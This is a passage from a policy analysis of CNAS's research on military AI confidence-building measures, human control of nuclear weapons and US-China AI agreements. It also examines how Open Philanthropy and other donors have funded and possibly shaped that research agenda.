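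Two related measures are simpler. States could mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show how much they do without human control. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show a rival real missiles, but a rival could not check a marking against the software it describes. Even an honest marking could mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems. States could also keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or airliner routes. The areas where this would help most are often claimed by two countries, and staying away might look like giving up the claim.

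### Does safer testing make a rival more dangerous?

Another group of proposals deals with accidents. Leaders could stress publicly that military AI needs thorough testing, publish how their forces test it, or agree on international testing standards. The US already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them but not releasing its own. Civilian scientists from rival countries could also work together on AI safety, as American and Soviet scientists did on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission in 1975.

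The main objection to these measures is that making a rival's military AI more reliable could also make its weapons more effective. Suppose better testing cuts the error rate of a rival's targeting system from one in ten to one in a hundred. Its drones will be less likely to attack the wrong target in a crisis, but also more likely to hit the right one in a war. Whether the help is worthwhile depends on how likely an accident is to start a war and how likely a deliberate war is anyway. Horowitz and Scharre don't try to settle this. They suggest sharing only general information about how testing is organised, which would reduce the risk of improving a rival's weapons. It would probably reduce the benefit too, since such general advice may not make the weapons safer either.

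In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues are more optimistic about separating safety from performance. The paper, which came out of a workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, applies CBMs to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Two of its 23 authors worked at CNAS. The measures include crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models and their risks, watermarks for AI-generated content, joint exercises to find weaknesses, and shared datasets and evaluations. Because private companies build most of these models, AI laboratories could carry out many of the measures themselves.

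Shoker and colleagues argue that states can cooperate on safety without sharing research that improves performance. They contrast a model's knowledge of nuclear physics with its refusal to explain how to build a bomb. A company can share its methods for producing refusals without making anyone's model better at physics. This argument works for refusals, but it doesn't answer the objection about weapons, because a targeting system that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and more effective.

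In 2026 Horowitz looked for measures that might avoid the problem. His model is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon without making the weapon more powerful. He thinks an equivalent for AI would be among the easiest confidence-building measures to agree on, but says it "remains unclear" how it would work technically.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

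The last two proposals in the CNAS report are the closest to arms control. Under one, nuclear powers would agree that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated version called Perimeter, though exactly how it works is disputed.

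A government with a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically after a nuclear attack, has less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning, because it is sure of retaliation. Without the system, it may be more tempted to strike before it loses the chance. Horowitz and Scharre think that cheating on an agreement to keep humans in control would matter little, because most states would sign only if they already did so, but by the same reasoning the agreement might change little.

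Their other nuclear proposal is a ban on uncrewed bombers, fighters and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. It would not affect missiles, which have never had crews. To their knowledge, no country had deployed such craft as of 2021, and countries usually find it easier to forgo a weapon than to give up one they already have. But some may want uncrewed craft because they can stay hidden at sea or in the air for very long periods. Russia was reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and its officials had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

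In his 2026 article, which credits Carnegie with part of its funding, Horowitz tries to explain which countries would take such risks. He thinks this depends largely on how confident a country is in its "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with secure submarines and missiles has little reason to hand decisions to an unreliable machine. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, and he thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear craft fits the pattern. He also suggests that autocrats might prefer machines to soldiers who could disobey them. Horowitz acknowledges that all this is theory, because there is almost no evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems.

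The theory implies that the countries most willing to sign the proposed agreement on human control would tend to be those least likely to automate. Horowitz accepts that insecure nuclear powers may refuse.

He also gives reasons to doubt that a human in charge is enough. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, before their expectations match its abilities. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in experiments that people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer warning of an American nuclear attack. Someone who trusted the system more might have passed the warning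 on. Too little trust could also be dangerous, if officers ignored a good system that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

### What governments have done since

Several governments have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American promise is broader because "informing" would cover early warning. Under the 2024 statement, a leader could control the decision and still launch because of a machine's false alarm.

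Horowitz gives France, China, Britain and the US as examples of countries that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His examples don't include Russia, Pakistan or North Korea, the countries his theory suggests are more likely to take risks.

The closest thing to the proposed code of conduct is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department published in February 2023. Horowitz says sixty countries have endorsed it. He was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, so he may have had a chance to bring his ideas into government, but that is not evidence that the 2021 report shaped the declaration.

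In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi also agreed to hold a regular US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to create a communication channel for incidents involving it. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats these as CBMs rather than arms control because they are voluntary and have no means of enforcement or verification. The channel resembles the hotline in Horowitz and Scharre's incidents agreement, but it has no accompanying rules of the road. Horowitz still presented the full agreement as a possibility in his 2026 article.

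Unofficial talks may have contributed to the September agreement. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), published about a week earlier, describes a dialogue between American and Chinese experts whose work helps inform official discussions. The experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. This supports the case for Track II dialogues in general, though it doesn't connect the agreement to CNAS.

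According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military AI decisions beyond those about nuclear weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in two ways. He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower version would allow the autonomous boat to fire on a patrol, because a single shot is hardly a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

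Traditional arms control was faring worse. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House, Horowitz's institute, suggests in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field. The institute is starting a project to look for measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept.

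## From a working group to a standing programme

Open Philanthropy's September 2021 grant funded an 18-month CNAS working group with a single task. The project that CNAS built after the July 2022 grant has lasted more than four years and now covers chip supply, Chinese politics, biological weapons and the prospect of machines as capable as people.

### The working group and Carnegie's talks

The working group was to study confidence-building measures with American, Russian, Chinese and European experts. Open Philanthropy's funding would have lasted until about March 2023, and Russia invaded Ukraine five months into that period. Neither CNAS nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published a list of members, a record of meetings or a paper under the group's name. Some confidentiality is normal when experts from rival countries meet, but outsiders can't tell what the funding produced.

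The best clues come from another funder, Carnegie Corporation of New York, which made an 18-month grant to CNAS on 2 September 2021 for Track II dialogues among countries with nuclear weapons. Experts in the dialogues were to draft two agreements, one on human control over nuclear launch decisions and one on keeping incidents between autonomous systems from escalating. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed both that January. When Carnegie renewed its support in June 2023, it described a dialogue of American, European, Russian and Chinese experts, the same mix as in Open Philanthropy's grant. The two funders were probably paying for the same meetings, though neither mentions the other.

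If so, the talks were at least meant to continue after the invasion. Carnegie's 2023 grant was to "continue" a dialogue that still included Russians, and in June 2024 Carnegie funded further talks with both China and Russia. But these plans were written when Carnegie awarded the money, and they don't show who attended.

The 2024 money came from a grant that also supports CNAS's work on US-China competition. The grant pays CNAS both to study how the US should respond to Chinese breakthroughs in quantum technology and to talk with Chinese experts about the military risks of AI.

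CNAS also planned to use the talks to develop a shared glossary for discussions of AI and nuclear stability, but it does not seem to have published one. The Brookings Institution has published a glossary from a separate dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing that began in 2019, in which the American and Chinese teams set out to write parallel glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has gained ten terms since it first appeared.

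A glossary is useful because the two sides can mean different things by the same words. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who is now an adjunct fellow at CNAS, joined unofficial US-China talks around 2020. He told DefenseScoop (2024) that the Americans took a while to grasp that their Chinese counterparts defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. With differing definitions, a ban on such weapons could restrict one country much more than the other. A senior official recalled a Chinese official proposing a "75% safety level", possibly as a joke, which the Americans took to mean accepting a one-in-four chance of an accident.

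The most concrete result of unofficial talks to appear on CNAS's website is a white paper on testing military AI. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed it in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion. Russians had attended earlier meetings. Work on the paper therefore began around the time the working group's term ended, and CNAS does not connect the paper to any grant.

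Many of its 22 practices are what a careful engineer would want anyway, such as testing in realistic conditions and planning for tests from the start of a design. Others ask more of governments:

- identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command and control;
- check for new hazards before moving a system to a different kind of operation;
- set standards for investigating serious incidents;
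- publish parts of their testing process.

The experts also wanted governments to consider which practices could go into a binding agreement, though it is easier for experts to agree on such practices than for armies to adopt them. All of this concerns how to organise testing rather than how to fix a particular weapon, so it is the sort of help Horowitz and Scharre thought a state could give a rival fairly safely.

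Other donors paid for the most detailed follow-up to Horowitz and Scharre's proposed incidents agreement. In 2023 Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 for it and advised a German fund, Effektiv Spenden's Zukunft Bewahren, to give another $100,000 for a workshop. Together the two gifts were almost twice as large as Open Philanthropy's working-group grant.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the workshop, which brought together officials, officers, scholars and staff from AI companies. They discussed a draft paper by CNAS and then played through a crisis set in the South China Sea in 2030. Each team had a different set of confidence-building measures in place before the crisis began.

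The draft exposed a gap in a 2014 US-China memorandum on encounters at sea. The memorandum takes its definition of a "military vessel" from two other documents, and that definition seems to exclude vessels without crews. CNAS also chose to cover remotely piloted craft along with autonomous ones, because a rival can't distinguish the two from a distance. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) appears to be the finished version of the draft.

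### The project and its change of name

CNAS announced its AI Safety and Stability project on 17 August 2022, listing three lines of work and crediting Open Philanthropy with the funding (CNAS 2022). The project's current page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, lists five and credits Coefficient Giving.

| Subject | August 2022 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Anticipating, preventing and mitigating AI failures | Dangerous capabilities in cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability and finance; loss of control over AI agents; risks from US-China competition |
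| Military AI | Better Defense Department processes for safe and trusted AI | Much the same |
| Compute governance (policy on the chips and data centres that AI needs) | Understanding and shaping the opportunities | The same, with the aim of preserving US "advantage and leverage" |
| China | Not a separate line | How Chinese leaders make decisions on AI and stability |
| Economic security tools | Not a separate line | Using them to shape how AI develops and spreads |

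Two of the original lines of research have hardly changed. The larger change is in whose security the project is meant to serve. In 2022 CNAS wanted confidence-building measures that would "improve stability among all nations". The current description doesn't mention these measures, although stability remains in the project's name and several lines of research concern US-China risk. The newest titles on the project's reading list cover Chinese AI models, chip shortages, chip smuggling and countries' efforts to build their own AI.

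Much of this broadening came early. By July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, CNAS researchers had advised the White House on risk assessments for the most capable models, and one had co-written a paper on regulating them. *Sharper* (2023), a digest of their work that CNAS published that month, still has the old project name.

The June 2025 grant uses the new name, so CNAS probably replaced "Safety" with "Security" during those two years. It does not appear to have given a reason. Washington's vocabulary was also changing, and in June 2025 the government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CNAS may have followed that trend, or it may have wanted a name that suited work on chips and trade.

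### What the money has paid for

The reading list is weak evidence of who funded a report, because it includes Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report, which credits only Carnegie and came out 19 months before the project existed. The acknowledgements in each report are better evidence.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Scharre and Megan Lamberth, is an early report that credits Open Philanthropy "in part". It appeared only three months after the July 2022 grant, so earlier money may have funded some of the work. Scharre and Lamberth compared cases from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties to examine why some attempts to restrict weapons succeed and others fail.

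Scharre and Lamberth concluded that the success of a weapons restriction depends on its desirability and feasibility. States want a restriction when a weapon's horror or disruptiveness outweighs its military value, and military value usually counts most. Feasibility depends on a clear line, the practical ability to obey it, a way to check on others, and a small number of countries whose agreement is necessary. "No gas" was a clear line, while the limits on submarine warfare failed because they were impractical to obey. They think fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does.

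They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but that bans on particular uses might work. Their criteria help explain why Carnegie's experts took up human control of nuclear launches. The rule is simple, and few countries need to agree to it. But it would be hard to verify, since no government will let a rival inspect its nuclear command system.

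The more recent reports with a confirmed credit are about economics and infrastructure, subjects that would not have fitted easily into the working group of 2021. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI*, which thanks Coefficient Giving, examines the commercial incentives behind AI on the premise that private companies now lead its development. The researchers interviewed experts, travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area and the United Arab Emirates, and discussed their findings at a workshop in Washington. *Global Compute and National Security*, for which CNAS credits Open Philanthropy, covers the vast stocks of specialised chips that advanced AI requires.

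CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is closer to the original theme, but its funder is unconfirmed. It examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the US and China. It uses "informed speculation", which means assuming that AGI exists or soon will, then reasoning from history and current politics. It covers five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth, control of information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad.

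Its main conclusion is that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance. A country would still have to put AGI to uses worth the cost, and it might fail. Another finding is that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

The recommendations are in tension. Under them, the US would open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. It would also rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Each step may be prudent for the US, but a Chinese official who read the list could reasonably conclude that the talks were a way to buy time.

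CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) is not on the project's reading list, and its funder is also unconfirmed. Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and two colleagues brought together existing research on AI and on the American, Chinese and Russian nuclear forces. They argue that the danger of any use depends on what role humans keep, whether the AI could become a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. An AI system that sorts satellite images for several analysts would worry them less than one that provides the only warning of an attack. They want criteria for human involvement in all nuclear-related processes, not only the decision to launch.

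The reading list also includes three reports from early 2025 whose funder is unconfirmed. According to CNAS (2025), Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* examines how US-China competition could affect norms of conflict, state power, bioethics and catastrophic risk. The other two, both by Josh Wallin, continue the work on military processes. *Safe and Effective* calls for testing that is repeated and adjusted as the technology changes. *Lessons in Learning* addresses coordination between autonomous aircraft, which must be programmed to work together because they cannot improvise as pilots from different units can.

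Some of CNAS's work on catastrophic AI risk is unrelated to these grants. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers credit only Founders Pledge, which made a separate grant of $156,770 for work on detecting and responding to AI threats. They reviewed the US government's current arrangements and the White House's AI Action Plan to examine how the government can prepare for dangerous AI without overregulating it. They found that a few companies hold most of the expertise and that the voluntary agreements for sharing information with government are likely to be inadequate.

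The report recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, protecting whistleblowers by law and drawing up plans for mandatory testing in case voluntary methods fail. It also argues that waiting for firm evidence could hurt the industry, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. The subject matches the first line of work in the AI Security and Stability project almost exactly, and CNAS includes the report on the project's reading list.

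### The AI Policy Lab

CNAS now also has an AI Policy Lab, which is meant to bring industry, researchers and national security officials together through workshops and joint research. Twelve of the 13 experts named on the project's page are among the 26 people on the lab's page. Three of the nine publications on the lab's page are also on the project's list, including the report on who will profit from AI.

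The Lab also has outside fellows, including Shanahan and Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at the AI company Anthropic. CNAS doesn't say when the Lab was founded or who funds it. Because so many staff are shared, Coefficient Giving's money probably supports some of the people who work there, but that doesn't mean it made a grant to the Lab.

### Does the money steer the debate?

CNAS names its donors every year, and Open Philanthropy published these grants itself, so CNAS is not a good example of the secrecy that critics of think-tank funding often object to. Michael Schaffer, for instance, argued in a January 2025 Politico article, cited by InfluenceWatch, that "dark money" was tainting Washington's think tanks. CNAS's donor list has been vague about the size of donations, though. In 2020 its top band was "$500,000+", which would not distinguish a donor of $600,000 from one of several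 million.

A harder objection is that a large donor can decide which questions Washington's experts spend their time on. The 2025 grant's yearly average is about a fifth of what CNAS spent in 2024. If that money pays researchers to study loss of control and compute governance, officials will hear more about those subjects and perhaps less about others, such as bias or surveillance.

CNAS responds that it keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its work, takes no institutional positions and does not lobby. These policies are a good safeguard against a donor who wants to change a conclusion, but they do little to limit a donor's influence over the earlier choice of subject.

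The Founders Pledge grant shows how that choice can work. Before the research was done, Founders Pledge listed ideas for CNAS to explore, including protection for whistleblowers, a safety review board and crisis plans adapted to AI. The report recommends a whistleblower law, a mechanism for reviewing incidents and updated response plans. CNAS may well have proposed these ideas itself, and they may be good ones, but either way Founders Pledge had a fair idea of what the report would recommend.

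CNAS also has many other donors with their own interests. According to figures that InfluenceWatch takes from a funding tracker, it received about $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, $4.0 million from the US government and $2.8 million from foreign governments. A weapons manufacturer and a funder worried about catastrophe will not always want the same research, which gives CNAS some protection from any single donor, though less since the 2025 grant. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving altered a CNAS finding. It is much more likely that they influenced its research agenda, as grants for work on a chosen subject are meant to do.

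### The Pentagon pulls back

Funding research doesn't guarantee that officials will listen to it. In July 2025, a month after the largest of the grants, the Pentagon stopped its staff from taking part in think-tank events. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) describes confusion inside the department over what the new rules covered.

The 2026 decision to limit ties with CNAS was narrow. On 27 February Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), a memo that cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions from the 2026-27 academic year. Two of the 93 were at CNAS, compared with 21 at Harvard. Officers already on a fellowship could finish it. The memo does not mention research contracts, briefings or the use of CNAS reports.

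Hegseth wrote that the department would stop investing in institutions that fail to sharpen officers' abilities or that undermine American values, but he gave no reason specific to CNAS. His criteria for replacement institutions include "minimal relationships with adversaries" and few public statements opposing the department. CNAS might struggle to meet either criterion because it holds talks with Chinese and Russian experts and publishes advice on how the Pentagon should test its weapons.

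Two officers a year are a small loss to CNAS's research, but such fellows can tell researchers how a testing office works in practice and take what they learn back to their next command. Carrie Lee, who used to teach senior officers, told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that the department was "cutting itself off from a major engine of research" while embracing AI.

The ban on events may matter more. CNAS's workshop on autonomous craft depended on serving officers and defence officials attending, and without them researchers have to guess which proposals an armed service could follow. Work on military AI is the most exposed to the ban because the Pentagon is its main audience. Work on chips and economic policy can still reach Congress and other departments.

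Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, told The Washington Times (2026) that a later administration could reverse the changes because none of them is written into law, though he thought relations might not return to exactly what they were.
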